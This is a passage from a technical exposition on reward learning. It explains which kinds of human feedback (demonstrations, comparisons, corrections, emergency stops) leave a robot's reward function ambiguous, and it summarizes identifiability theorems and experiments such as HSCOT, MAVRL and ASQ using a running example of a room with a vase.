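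The second step has a gap. For Proposition 1, Larian and colleagues suppose that another trajectory visits a state whose features lie outside the span of the first trajectory's features. Comparing the two trajectories then gives a direction that no E-stop on the first can provide. But the E-stop region reflects stops on all trajectories in the environment, which together might imply the same inequality. The proof of Proposition 2 has the same gap. It shows that a comparison between different starting states can give a direction that one particular correction doesn't, but it doesn't rule out that several corrections combined would provide it.

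The strict claims can fail. Every route in the room starts from the same door, so the owner can express every comparison as a correction, and both types of feedback leave a twelfth of the sphere. With only one feature, a single informative E-stop shows whether its weight is positive or negative, so comparisons add no more information.

The 2026 paper adds a similar proposition for demonstrations and states the missing assumption. For each of the other types, at least one correct comparison must not be implied by its constraints, and the weights that violate this comparison must have positive volume. This is almost the same as assuming the conclusion, but it is still useful because Larian and colleagues list conditions that a reader can check in a particular environment. For demonstrations, there must be two suboptimal trajectories whose order the demonstrations leave open. For corrections,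 there must be at least two starting states and a comparison between them that the corrections do not imply.

Exact ties cause a separate problem. The 2026 definitions count only comparisons with a clear winner, but allow the teacher to demonstrate every optimal trajectory. If an owner finds the carpet and the long way equally good, and both better than the vase, demonstrating both routes implies w1 = w2, which reduces the region to an arc with no area. Comparisons with a clear winner leave a wedge, so demonstrations are more informative in this case.

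In 2019, Brown and colleagues proved a more modest claim that avoids these difficulties. They showed that a complete ranking of policies leaves no more ambiguity about the reward than knowing the optimal policy does. Whether it leaves less, and how much less, depends on the environment.

### Small budgets favour demonstrations

A human teacher would not give three million answers. When Larian and colleagues limited each type of feedback to five queries in the 2026 paper, demonstrations left the smallest region, followed by comparisons, corrections and E-stops.

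Demonstrations do well because each one implies many comparisons, one for every alternative action at every state along the way. With four possible moves per state, a three-step demonstration yields nine inequalities, although some may be redundant, while a comparison, a correction or an E-stop yields only one. Larian and colleagues count each of these as one query, which ignores how much more work it can be to demonstrate a task than to choose between two videos. The inequalities from a demonstration also assume that the teacher's actions were better than alternatives the teacher may never have considered.

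Larian and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight budgets between 1 and 20 queries to see how the ranking changes with the budget. They drew 100 random sets of feedback for each type and budget, and measured the share of the unit disk that remained. A single demonstration left only a sliver. Comparisons left a much larger region at first, but it shrank steadily and was nearly as small as that of demonstrations at 15 to 20 queries. The regions left by corrections and E-stops levelled off while still large.

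Demonstrations had the smallest measured region at every budget up to 20, so the measurements do not show the crossover the paper describes, in which comparisons overtake demonstrations as the budget grows. The claim that comparisons eventually do better comes from the exhaustive experiment and the theory, and the number of queries this would take in practice is unknown.

Larian and colleagues attribute the plateau for E-stops to Lemma 1, but the lemma explains little in a grid with two features, because any run that visits both kinds of cell has features that span the whole plane. A likelier cause is that time cancels out, as in the room. If each cell has one of the two features and the halted run is as long as the original, a press reveals only which kind of cell the teacher prefers. Every press then yields the same inequality, so half of the disk remains however many times the teacher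 presses.

The plateau for corrections must have a different cause, because it cannot be permanent. Exhaustive corrections imply everything that demonstrations imply, so enough corrections must shrink the region at least to the size that exhaustive demonstrations leave. After 20 random corrections, it was still far larger. A flat curve may therefore mean either that more feedback of the same kind would not shrink the region further, as with these E-stops, or only that random queries rarely include the informative cases.

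Jeon and colleagues found a similar pattern when the learner could choose its own queries. Demonstrations removed a lot of ambiguity at first but soon removed little more, while comparisons worked more slowly but eventually removed more in total. The experiment used eight 25-by-25 grids, four for teaching and four for testing, with each cell's red, green and blue values as features. For each of 50 true reward functions, the learner made ten queries, choosing those expected to leave the smallest feasible region.

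A learner that could use both types started with demonstrations and later switched to comparisons. It ended with a smaller volume, a smaller diameter and lower regret in the test grids than a learner limited to demonstrations, and it needed fewer questions than one limited to comparisons. The simulated teachers never made mistakes, so the experiment isolates the effect of the geometry. Demonstrations quickly show what the best behaviour looks like, and comparisons can then rank the alternatives that the demonstrations left unranked.

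## What stays unknown after unlimited feedback, and what can settle it?

Some wrong reward functions produce exactly the same feedback as the true one, so more of that feedback can never rule them out. Ng and Russell proved a basic version of this in 2000 for a learner that knows the environment and sees an expert's best action in every state. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result. Let R list the reward of every state. Let P_π hold the probabilities of moving between states under the expert's policy π, and P_a the probabilities if the agent takes action a instead. With discount factor γ, the policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

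$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the total reward expected from each state onwards. The inequality therefore means that the expert's action leads to states worth at least as much, on average, as those reached by any other action. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies it, because every behaviour is then equally good, including the one the learner saw.

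### When ambiguity is harmless

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat a source of feedback as a function f from reward functions to data. If R* is the true reward, unlimited feedback gives the learner f(R*), and the learner may settle on any R′ with f(R′) = f(R*). The source therefore divides all reward functions into groups whose members produce the same data.

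An application, such as computing the best policy, is another function g of the reward. The ambiguity is harmless for that application if

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2),$$

so that every member of a group would serve equally well.

In the room with the vase, each route's three feature counts add up to ten, so adding the same amount to all three weights raises every route's total equally. The careful weights (−0.36, −0.48, −0.80) and the weights (0.73, 0.61, 0.29), which also have length one, therefore produce the same differences between routes. Under both, the long way scores 0.48 more than the carpet route, which scores 0.40 more than the vase route. But the second set's positive weights describe an owner who enjoys walking, carpets and being near vases.

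Comparing the three completed routes can never show the robot which of these two owners it works for. This is harmless while the robot only has to cross this room, because the long way is best for both owners. It becomes harmful in a bare-floored corridor with two paths, where the careful owner wants the four-step path and the cheerful owner wants the ten-step one. If the robot works for the careful owner but has settled on the cheerful owner's weights, its regret in the corridor is 2.16.

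### Two ways to rewrite a reward

Potential shaping changes a reward function without changing which behavior is optimal. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a step from s to s′. The robot gains a state's potential when it enters that state and loses it when it leaves.

Suppose the carpet route starts with a plain square, crosses four carpet squares and ends with a plain one. The first carpet square has a potential of 10, all other squares have a potential of zero, and there is no discounting. For the careful owner, the rewards are:

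| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −0.36 | −0.84 | −0.84 | −0.84 | −0.84 | −0.36 | −4.08 |
| Shaped reward | −0.36 | 9.16 | −10.84 | −0.84 | −0.84 | −0.36 | −4.08 |

The shaped reward makes the first carpet square look rewarding, but people who judge only complete crossings could not notice. A clip that ends after two steps would reveal the difference, since its total is −1.20 under the true reward and 8.80 under the shaped one. The linear form used so far rules out this ambiguity by assumption, because its three weights cannot express a bonus for one particular square. A neural network that can score every step separately could learn such a bonus.

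Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment. Skalse and colleagues describe a second transformation, S′-redistribution, which is guaranteed to preserve them only while the environment stays the same. When a step has several possible random outcomes, S′-redistribution moves reward between them while keeping the average reward fixed.

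Say a polished square near the vase makes the robot slip 10% of the time and land beside the vase. For the careful owner, landing safely is worth −0.36 and slipping is worth −1.16, an average of −0.44. A reward function that gives −0.60 for landing safely and +1.00 for slipping has the same average, so the robot would behave identically under both. If someone then waxes the floor and the chance of slipping rises to 50%, the true average falls to −0.76, but the average under the second reward function rises to +0.20, which gives the robot a reason to seek out the polished square.

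The damage has no upper limit, because the learner knows only one average of two unknown numbers and the waxed floor depends on a different average of the same two. For any value of the second average, some pair of numbers fits both. Skalse and colleagues prove in general that wherever the probabilities change, the learned reward can take any expected value in the new environment. The result requires a reward that may depend on where a step ends, since a reward that depends only on the current state and action can't be redistributed among the possible next states.

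### What each kind of feedback leaves open

The table sets out theorems by Skalse and colleagues on what unlimited feedback leaves undetermined. The theorems hold if the learner's model of the teacher is right and, for the noisy sources, β is known. A clip here is a stretch of behaviour of any length. Impossible steps are those the environment never allows, and unreachable steps are those that no run from a starting state can include.

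| Feedback | What stays undetermined | Always enough to find a best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations | Everything except which actions are best in each state | Yes |
| Boltzmann demonstrations | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of clips | The scale and the rewards of impossible steps; in some environments, everything except the order of the rewards and which of them are zero | No |
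| Noisy comparisons of clips | The rewards of impossible steps | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of complete runs | At least the scale, the rewards of unreachable steps, and shaping with equal potential at every start | No |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | The rewards of unreachable steps, and shaping with equal potential at every start | Yes |

The rows on demonstrations assume that the learner sees the whole policy. If it sees only runs, the reward is more ambiguous, because runs don't show what an optimal expert would do in states that are unreachable or that the expert avoids.

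Optimal demonstrations leave almost everything about the reward unknown, but they are enough for the robot to act well in the same environment because they show the best actions there. Noiseless comparisons can contain more information about the reward and still not be enough for the robot to act well in that environment.

### Why a teacher's mistakes are informative

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, by Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, gives an example in which consistent comparisons don't determine the best action. An agent chooses between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of yielding a prize or −10. The agent should gamble if the prize is 11, because the gamble is then worth 0.5 on average, but play safe if the prize is 9, because the gamble is then worth −0.5. With either prize, a consistent teacher who compares outcomes ranks winning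 above the safe result and the safe result above losing. The comparisons therefore reveal the order of the three outcomes but not the sizes of the gaps between them, which the best action depends on.

A Boltzmann teacher makes more mistakes when two options are close in value, so the error rate measures the gap:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{better})}{P(\text{worse})} = \beta \times (\text{difference in reward}).$$

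With β = 0.1, this teacher prefers winning to the safe result 75% of the time if the prize is 11 and 71% of the time if it is 9. In both cases, it prefers the safe result to losing 73% of the time. The gamble is worth taking exactly when the teacher prefers winning to the safe result more often than it prefers the safe result to losing, so the learner can choose well without knowing β.

The effect is just as strong in the room example. Answers from an error-free careful owner leave a twelfth of the sphere of weight vectors possible. Answers from a Boltzmann owner with a known β eventually reveal that the gaps are 0.48 and 0.40. Among weight vectors of length one, only the careful weights and the cheerful weights fit those gaps.

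The learner gets this information slowly. It needs about 1,400 answers to tell 75% from 71% with a 5% chance of error in each direction. With β = 1, it has to wait for much rarer mistakes. The teacher would wrongly choose the safe result over winning once in 60,000 answers if the prize is 11, and once in 8,000 if it is 9.

It also depends on the exact form of the mistakes, as Skalse and colleagues stress. Suppose the teacher presses the wrong button 10% of the time, regardless of the options. The teacher then expresses both preferences correctly 90% of the time, and a learner that assumes Boltzmann noise concludes that the prize is 10, whatever its true size.

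The teacher can reveal gaps more directly by comparing the gamble itself with the safe action. One consistent answer then shows whether the prize is above or below 10. With unlimited consistent choices between gambles over complete runs, the only unknowns left are the scale, the rewards of unreachable steps, and shaping with equal potential at every start. These theorems concern what the answers contain, but people may find gambles harder to judge than outcomes.

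### Do people judge the rewards in a clip or the decisions?

So far the teacher has scored a clip by its partial return, the sum of the rewards inside it. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge how good the decisions in it were. A clip's regret adds up, over its steps, how far each action falls short of the best one available:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big].$$

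V*(s) is the most reward an agent can expect from state s, and Q*(s, a) is the most it can expect from s if it first takes action a. Regret in this sense measures a short stretch of behaviour, whereas elsewhere it compares whole policies.

If preferences follow regret, unlimited comparisons always reveal the optimal policies. A clip has zero regret, the minimum possible, exactly when all its actions are optimal. The teacher therefore ranks these clips highest, and the learner can identify the best actions from them. This also holds for a perfectly consistent teacher. In the gamble with a prize of 11, for example, such a teacher prefers the gamble even when the clip shows a loss.

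Knox and colleagues identify three cases in which unlimited comparisons may not reveal the optimal policies, if preferences follow partial return. The first is when the teacher is perfectly consistent. The second is when each clip is a single step, because such clips contain no evidence about the discount factor. The third is when tasks can end at different times, and it affects noisy teachers too. When two clips have the same length, adding a constant to the reward of every step raises both totals equally and changes no answer. In the room, adding 1 per step changes the careful owner's time weight from −0.36 to 0.64, so the robot would do better to wander on bare floor than to reach the door.

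This result differs from the table, where noisy comparisons of clips leave almost nothing unknown, because the two use different kinds of comparison. Skalse and colleagues let the teacher compare clips of any length, including a single step against no step, which shows directly whether the step is good or bad. Knox and colleagues compare only clips of equal length, as is common in practice. A designer can therefore remove this ambiguity by showing clips of different lengths, provided people do judge a clip by adding up its rewards.

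Knox and colleagues recruited participants online to find out how people judge clips, and taught them a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and most moves cost a dollar or two. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed people who seemed not to understand the game, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. The regret model predicted these preferences better than partial return did, and the rewards learned with it led to better policies.

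The participants had learned the rewards in advance, however, and could often see what a good driver would do. Teachers can judge decisions this way only if they can recognize good ones. The theorem also guarantees less than strict identifiability, since it recovers the best policies for one environment but may not establish how much worse the alternatives are.

### Changing the environment

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count what a single environment leaves open. Their demonstrator trades reward against keeping its actions varied, which produces choices much like those of a Boltzmann teacher. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies n(k − 1) of them, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one, so n numbers remain free. For a room with 30 squares and four moves, that means 120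 unknowns, 90 equations and 30 free numbers, one for each square. Any choice of these numbers gives a reward that explains the behaviour perfectly:

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[v(s')\big].$$

Here λ sets how much the demonstrator values variety. The free number for state s, v(s), acts as a potential with its sign reversed.

Cao and colleagues prove that a second policy can determine the reward up to a constant if its demonstrator has the same reward but either a different discount factor or a sufficiently different environment. The carpet square shows why a different discount factor helps. With no discounting, a potential of 10 adds a bonus and an equal deduction, which cancel. For a demonstrator with γ = 0.9, the deduction comes one step after the bonus and counts for only 9, so the square keeps a net bonus of 1, which can change the demonstrator's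 behaviour.

A different environment helps Cao and colleagues because their reward depends only on the state and the action. The term that disguises the reward includes an average over next states, so a disguise that works under one set of transition probabilities generally fails under another. If the reward may also depend on the next state, potential shaping remains undetectable in every environment with the same discount factor, though it does no harm to an optimal policy. S′-redistribution can do harm, but it is easier to detect. If the learner can work out the average reward on the polished floor both before and after waxing, it has two equations in two unknowns, and solving them gives −0.36 and −1.16.

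Amin and Singh consider a learner that chooses environments and watches an expert act optimally in each. They distinguish ambiguity caused by a poor choice of experiment from ambiguity caused by how people write down rewards. The second kind includes the reward's scale and any constant added to every state, which don't affect which behavior is optimal in environments that run forever. The all-zero reward also fits the expert's behavior after any series of experiments. If the learner can set the transition probabilities freely, a logarithmic number of experiments is enough to resolve the remaining ambiguity.

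A simple design shows how so few experiments can be enough. Suppose the learner knows which states are best and worst, and rewards are scaled so that the worst state has reward 0 and the best has reward 1. In every other state, the expert can either stay forever or accept a lottery that leads permanently to the best state with probability p and to the worst otherwise. The expert takes the lottery exactly when p is larger than the state's reward. The learner can choose a separate p for each state, so each experiment can halve the range of possible rewards for every state at once. Seven experiments therefore determine every reward to within 0.01.

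Nobody can rebuild a real kitchen this freely, so a learner may have to choose from a fixed list of environments. Amin and Singh show that repeatedly choosing the most informative environment on the list comes close to the best possible selection, up to logarithmic factors. Any part of the reward that no environment on the list tests stays unknown.

Larian and colleagues (2026) state that limit for linear rewards. If a second environment can produce a difference in feature counts outside the span of the differences the first can produce, then some wrong reward function fits all possible feedback from the first environment but conflicts with feedback from the second. The proof constructs such a function by taking a direction u at right angles to every difference in the first environment and adding a large enough multiple of it to the true weights. In the room, u is (1, 1, 1), and adding a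 multiple of it to the careful weights gives the cheerful ones. In the corridor, the two paths differ by six steps, and that difference, (6, 0, 0), is not at right angles to u, so one comparison there is enough to tell the owners apart.

Their algorithm, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT), is for a teacher who already knows the true reward and wants to convey it with few environments and few pieces of feedback. It works as follows:

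1. For every training environment, list the possible pieces of feedback and the inequalities they imply. Pool all the inequalities and delete exact duplicates.
2. Choose the environment that covers the most inequalities in the pool. Then choose the one that adds the most of those still missing, and continue until the chosen environments cover the whole pool.
3. Within the chosen environments, pick individual pieces of feedback in the same greedy way until they cover the pool.
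4. Give the feedback to the learner, which infers a reward and computes a policy from it.

Larian and colleagues tested HSCOT in two sets of 50 small worlds, one of 6-by-6 grids and one of mazes with lava. The worlds in each set shared one reward but had different layouts. The researchers held out ten worlds for testing and repeated the experiment ten times. As a baseline, they drew the same number of feedback items at random across environments. With HSCOT, the learner had zero regret in the unseen grids for every feedback type and almost none in the unseen mazes. With random feedback, regret remained in every case and was substantial in the grids.

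HSCOT also needed somewhat fewer environments than the random baseline. For demonstrations in the grids, it used 4.3 on average, compared with 5.2 for the baseline. Emergency stops in the lava mazes required the most environments, 12.0 for HSCOT and 15.0 for the baseline.

The random baseline is weak. A learner that doesn't know the true reward also couldn't run HSCOT, because the algorithm needs the correct answers to choose the questions. HSCOT may also do unnecessary work, since it removes duplicate inequalities but not those implied by a combination of others. Still, the results show that a few well-chosen environments can be enough when the test worlds resemble the training worlds. They give no assurance about features that don't vary in any of the training worlds.

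Some parts of a reward cannot be tested in any environment. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies experts who share a reward but face different dynamics. It gives conditions for recovering the reward up to a constant, and proves that recovery can fail when there are exogenous variables, which no action affects. For example, an owner may prefer sunny days, but a household robot cannot learn this from anything the owner does, because no action in their environment changes the weather. Not knowing the preference would matter only for a machine that could change the weather.

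### Mixing feedback types

One type of feedback can resolve ambiguity that another leaves. Skalse and colleagues prove that if each of two sources distinguishes some rewards that the other confuses, the two together leave strictly less ambiguity than either alone. In the room, comparisons of completed routes cannot distinguish the careful owner from the cheerful one, but a single emergency stop before the carpet can. Emergency stops alone would never reveal how the owner weighs time against crossing the carpet.

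The theorem is limited because most of the sources Skalse and colleagues study leave similar ambiguities within one environment. If a change to the reward function doesn't affect the data from any source, combining the sources won't reveal it. For example, if all the feedback comes from the polished floor before waxing, adding Boltzmann demonstrations to optimal ones does not reduce the ambiguity from S′-redistribution.

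With a finite amount of feedback, mixing types can also help because each is informative in different places. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six types in ten environments, mostly walking robots and motorway driving. The types were ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, scores for groups of similar situations, and comparisons between such groups. Each dataset had 10,000 clips of 50 steps or 10,000 groups. The two group-based types usually led to the best behaviour, but demonstrations worked best for a simulated swimmer. In some environments, every type led to much worse behaviour than training on the true reward did.

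*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) combines preferences, demonstrations, ratings and stops in one posterior. Each type of feedback has its own probability formula, so nobody has to decide by hand how many comparisons a demonstration should count for. Calculating the posterior exactly would be too slow, so a neural network learns an approximation, with an average and a variance for the reward of each action in each state.

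Their model of a stop differs from the standing-still reading. The teacher becomes more likely to intervene as the robot's mistakes add up. If Δ is the amount by which an action falls short of the best one, the probability of a stop at step τ, given none so far, is

$$1 - \exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_{t=1}^{\tau} \rho^{\,\tau - t}\, \Delta(s_t, a_t)\Big),$$

where λ is the teacher's strictness and ρ makes older mistakes count for less. With λ = 1, a careful owner would press with probability 0.59 just after the robot commits itself to the vase route, and with probability 0.38 just after it commits itself to the carpet. Since Δ depends on the best alternative, a stop can carry information about places the robot never visited. Under the standing-still reading it cannot.

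Baur and colleagues tested the method in three grid worlds and three standard control tasks. They scaled performance so that a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100. The table shows three of the six tasks.

| Task | Preferences | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 46.1 | 95.3 |
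| Lunar lander | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 93.5 |

The last column has an advantage because a learner with all four types also has more feedback in total. When Baur and colleagues gave every method the same amount of feedback, mixtures still matched or beat the best single type in the control tasks. In the grids, one informative type often did better than the same amount of feedback spread over several types.

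Baur and colleagues also measured how far the learned rewards were from the true ones, using EPIC, a distance that ignores potential shaping, scale and constants. In the cliff grid, the reward learned from all four types of feedback produced perfect behaviour even though its distance from the true reward was 0.48, where 0 would be a match. In a further test, they kept the learned rewards fixed and made the outcomes of actions more random. Performance in the grids fell less with all four types than with a single type, which suggests that mixing types had removed some of the ambiguity that matters when the environment changes. All the feedback was simulated, so it is still unclear how well the method would work with people.

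### Asking only about differences that change behaviour

A learner can also leave harmless ambiguity alone. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues criticize information gain because it treats all uncertainty about the weights as equally important. Suppose the robot is unsure whether the true weights are the careful ones or the variant with the carpet and vase weights swapped. Asking a reliable teacher (β = 10) whether the carpet is better than the vase yields 0.93 bits out of a possible 1. The answer doesn't help the robot cross the room, because the long way is best under both sets of weights.

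Their method begins with a designer who chooses an alignment measure f(w, w′), which is high when two reward functions agree in the respects that matter. The measure might compare how two rewards rank the behaviours that are likely after deployment. The learner then picks the question Q that is expected to leave the most agreement among the rewards it still considers plausible:

$$\max_Q \sum_q P(q \mid Q)\; \mathbb{E}_{w, w' \sim P(\cdot \mid Q, q)}\big[f(w, w')\big].$$

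To estimate this, the learner draws one set of reward functions from its current posterior and checks how well each pair agrees. For each possible answer, it gives more weight to pairs in which both reward functions make that answer likely, so it can reuse the same set for every answer. It doesn't need to know the true reward, because it treats each plausible reward in turn as the true one. Once all the plausible rewards agree under f, further questions have no value, even if the entropy is still high.

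Ellis and colleagues compared their method with information gain in three experiments where the learner asks questions in one setting and uses the reward in another:

- In an artificial task, 10 of the 15 features had a different distribution in the second setting.
- In a feeding task, the learner asked about one model of robot arm and then had to place a spoon with another.
- In a text task, the learner compared comments from a Reddit forum on veterinary questions and applied the result to a philosophy forum.

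Versions of the new method beat information gain in all three tasks, by up to 85%. The scoring used the same alignment measures that the new method optimizes, which favours it. In the text task, however, the version built for one measure scored worse on that measure than a version built for another. Simulated Boltzmann teachers gave all the answers, including those for the Reddit comments.

The method depends on where the designer expects the robot to work. If f covers only the room, the learner does not need to distinguish the careful owner from the cheerful one, and it will stop asking while both are still plausible. If f also covers the corridor, the two owners differ on the best path, so the learner looks for a question that tells them apart. Comparisons of the three routes cannot tell them apart, so the learner would have to ask about the corridor or use another kind of feedback.

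## Can the learner tell what the teacher meant?

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) illustrates a problem with learning from demonstrations. Someone is teaching a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. They keep the cup upright every time, but the arm passes a laptop at varying distances. The teacher may not mind how close the coffee comes to the laptop, or they may mind a great deal but have been too busy keeping the cup level to control the distance as well.

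Here the learner has to infer both the reward and how the teacher's choices depend on it from the same behaviour. If it already knew how the choices depend on the reward, it would only have to find the rewards that fit those choices.

### Attention multiplied by preference

The usual Boltzmann model has one rationality coefficient β for the whole task. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own coefficient β_i, which measures how consistently the teacher attends to that feature:

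$$P(\text{trajectory} \mid w, \beta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, w_i\, \Phi_i\Big).$$

The attention β_i and the weight w_i appear in this formula only as a product, so halving one and doubling the other leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. If β_i is zero, the predicted behaviour is the same for every value of w_i.

Two owners of the room with the vase can therefore look identical. One has the careful weights (−0.36, −0.48, −0.80) and attends to time and carpet (β = 1 for each) but forgets about the vase (β = 0). The other has the weights (−0.60, −0.80, 0), does not care about the vase, and attends to every feature with β = 0.6. Multiplying each weight by its β gives (−0.36, −0.48, 0) for both owners. When they demonstrate how to cross the room, each walks past the vase 56% of the time, takes the long way 27% of the time and crosses the carpet 17% of the time.

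Every new demonstration has the same probability under both explanations, so a robot that initially assigns them equal probability will still do so after a thousand demonstrations, with one bit of entropy left. Yet the two owners want different things. Walking past the vase gives the robot a regret of 0.88 with the forgetful owner and zero with the indifferent one, while taking the long way gives it a regret of zero with the forgetful owner and 1.20 with the indifferent one.

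### A question that names the feature

Merker and colleagues propose Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), a method in which the robot looks for features the teacher may have neglected and asks about them.

The robot first measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. If the teacher was controlling the tilt of the cup, the tilt should be about the same each time. If the distance to the laptop varies widely, the teacher was probably not controlling it.

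A variance that is wide for one feature may be narrow for another, so the robot needs something to compare each variance with. Merker and colleagues simulate demonstrators for every possible combination of attended and ignored features. They repeatedly draw ten demonstrations from each demonstrator and record the variance of each feature. This gives two reference distributions per feature, one from demonstrators who attended to it and one from those who ignored it.

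The robot then scores every set of features that the teacher might have neglected. A set's score is its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the observed variances if the teacher had neglected exactly those features. The robot keeps the set with the highest score. Because the method treats the variances as independent, with equal priors this is equivalent to deciding separately whether the teacher neglected each feature.

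A real table also holds objects that hardly anyone would care about, and distances to those will vary too. To avoid pointless questions, Merker and colleagues first ask a language model which features a typical person would consider necessary for the task, and drop the others. This step relies on general knowledge about people, so it can fail for an unusual person. If the teacher has a special reason to keep coffee away from an apple, but the language model classifies the apple as irrelevant, the robot won't ask about it.

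High variance does not show whether the teacher was indifferent to a feature or not paying attention to it, so the robot names the feature it is unsure about, such as the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account. It then fits one set of weights to all the demonstrations but assumes the teacher attended to different features in each batch. The parameter β, which represents this attention, is low for the neglected features and high for the others in the original demonstrations. In the new ones, it is high for the named features and low for the rest.

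Suppose the robot in the room asks about the vase, and the owner then attends only to the vase, with β = 1. An owner with the careful weights would walk past it in 9% of the new demonstrations, while the indifferent owner, who has no reason to prefer any route, would do so in 33%. Ten new demonstrations that all avoid the vase would multiply the odds in favour of the careful weights by 22.

The extra demonstrations help only because the robot assumes the owner is now attending to the vase. Each batch gives the robot only the product of the owner's attention and the weight the owner gives the vase, so it has two products but three unknowns: the weight, the attention before the question and the attention after it. If the owner forgets the vase again, the robot will conclude that the owner doesn't care about it.

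Low variance can mislead the robot as well. If the laptop is far away in every training run, its distance will vary little whether or not the teacher cares about it. The reference distributions for attention and neglect will then be nearly the same, so the robot will have little basis for deciding whether to ask.

### Testing ASQ in simulation and with people

In the main simulation, a Jaco robot arm carried a cup across a table. The reward depended on four features: the distance to a laptop, the distance to a person, the height above the table and how upright the cup was. A simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of these features, then up to five on whatever the robot asked about. Merker and colleagues scored the learned reward by averaging the true reward of the 20 test trajectories it ranked highest, as a fraction of the range across all test trajectories.

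With one neglected feature, ASQ did better than asking about random features and nearly as well as a version that was told which feature the teacher had neglected. There was little to improve when the neglected feature was height above the table, because trajectories that did well on the other three features tended to stay low anyway. The advantage remained with two neglected features, although its size depended on the pair. It also remained when four irrelevant objects were added and a language model filtered them out. The simulated teachers, however, ignored the neglected features completely and attended to the named ones on request, as the method assumes.

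Merker and colleagues then tested the questions on 12 people, who guided a real Franka robot arm by hand. Each person taught under three conditions: the robot only asked for more demonstrations, first showed how it would do the task, or named the feature it was unsure about. In each condition, participants gave three demonstrations for each of two neglected features, making 216 in all. Merker and colleagues added each person's demonstrations to a fixed initial set and measured the change in the normalized true reward.

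| Request | Average change |
|---|---|
| More demonstrations, no guidance | −0.018 |
| More demonstrations after watching the robot | −0.016 |
| More demonstrations after a named explanation | +0.021 |

More demonstrations of the same kind made the learned reward slightly worse, and only the named explanation improved it. The explanation's advantage over each of the other conditions was statistically significant, but the improvement was only about 2% of the range between the best and worst test trajectories.

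The comparison also changed two things at once, because the robot reweighted the demonstrations only after an explanation. Without reweighting, the demonstrations given after an explanation changed the reward by −0.017, about the same as in the other conditions. With reweighting in all three conditions, the explanation still did best, but the differences were no longer significant. The benefit in this study therefore came largely from the reweighting. Merker and colleagues reply that the explanation justifies the reweighting, because the robot has no grounds for assuming that the teacher attended to a particular feature unless the robot has named it.

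The study did not test the detection step, because the explanation always named the right feature. It also included no indifferent teachers. The researchers told all participants at the start that the mug should stay upright, close to the table, and away from electronics and people. The results are therefore evidence about whether asking a question can make up for inattention, but not about whether asking one can distinguish inattention from indifference.

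When the robot explained which feature was the problem, most people reported concentrating on that feature. Their demonstrations also became more variable on the features the robot had not named. When people watched the robot instead, they often misjudged which feature was the problem.

Unexpectedly, participants also differed more from one another on the named feature. In the laptop task, the standard deviation of their average scores for distance rose from 0.062 without guidance to 0.137 with an explanation, while the overall average hardly changed. Merker and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the robot's statement that it was uncertain about the distance to the laptop. Some people took it as a request to show a safe working distance, and others as a request to stay as far away as possible. The statement directed their attention to the laptop but didn't make clear what the robot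 needed to learn. A robot that pooled demonstrations from several people might even infer from the wider spread that they had neglected the laptop.

Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could first ask whether a feature matters and collect demonstrations only if it does. This would test for indifference more directly, if the teacher understands the question and answers truthfully.

### Separating goals from the way people pursue them

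Besides being inattentive, people put things off, misjudge risks and act out of habit, so their behaviour departs from their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that a machine cannot learn both these tendencies and a person's goals from behaviour alone, however long it watches.

They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). Suppose the owner of the room always takes the long way. Each row of the table fits this behavior perfectly.

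| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| Careful weights | Choose the best route |
| Careful weights with every sign reversed | Choose the worst route |
| Any weights at all | Take the long way whatever the reward |

This ambiguity remains even after watching the owner in other buildings. Someone who always picks the worst option under the reversed weights behaves the same in every building as someone who always picks the best option under the careful weights. A planner that ignores the reward and just lists what the owner does in each building also fits the behavior.

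Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not let an observer rule out the seemingly absurd ones in the lower two rows. They measure the complexity K of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Any planner and reward that explain a policy can be turned into a program for that policy, by applying the planner to the reward. The pair can therefore be at most slightly simpler than the policy itself. But the policy can also be turned into an explanation very cheaply. One way is to combine a planner that always outputs π with a reward of zero everywhere. Calling this pair (p₀, 0), we get

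$$K(p_0, 0) \;\le\; K(\pi) + c_1 \;\le\; K(p, R) + c_1 + c_2$$

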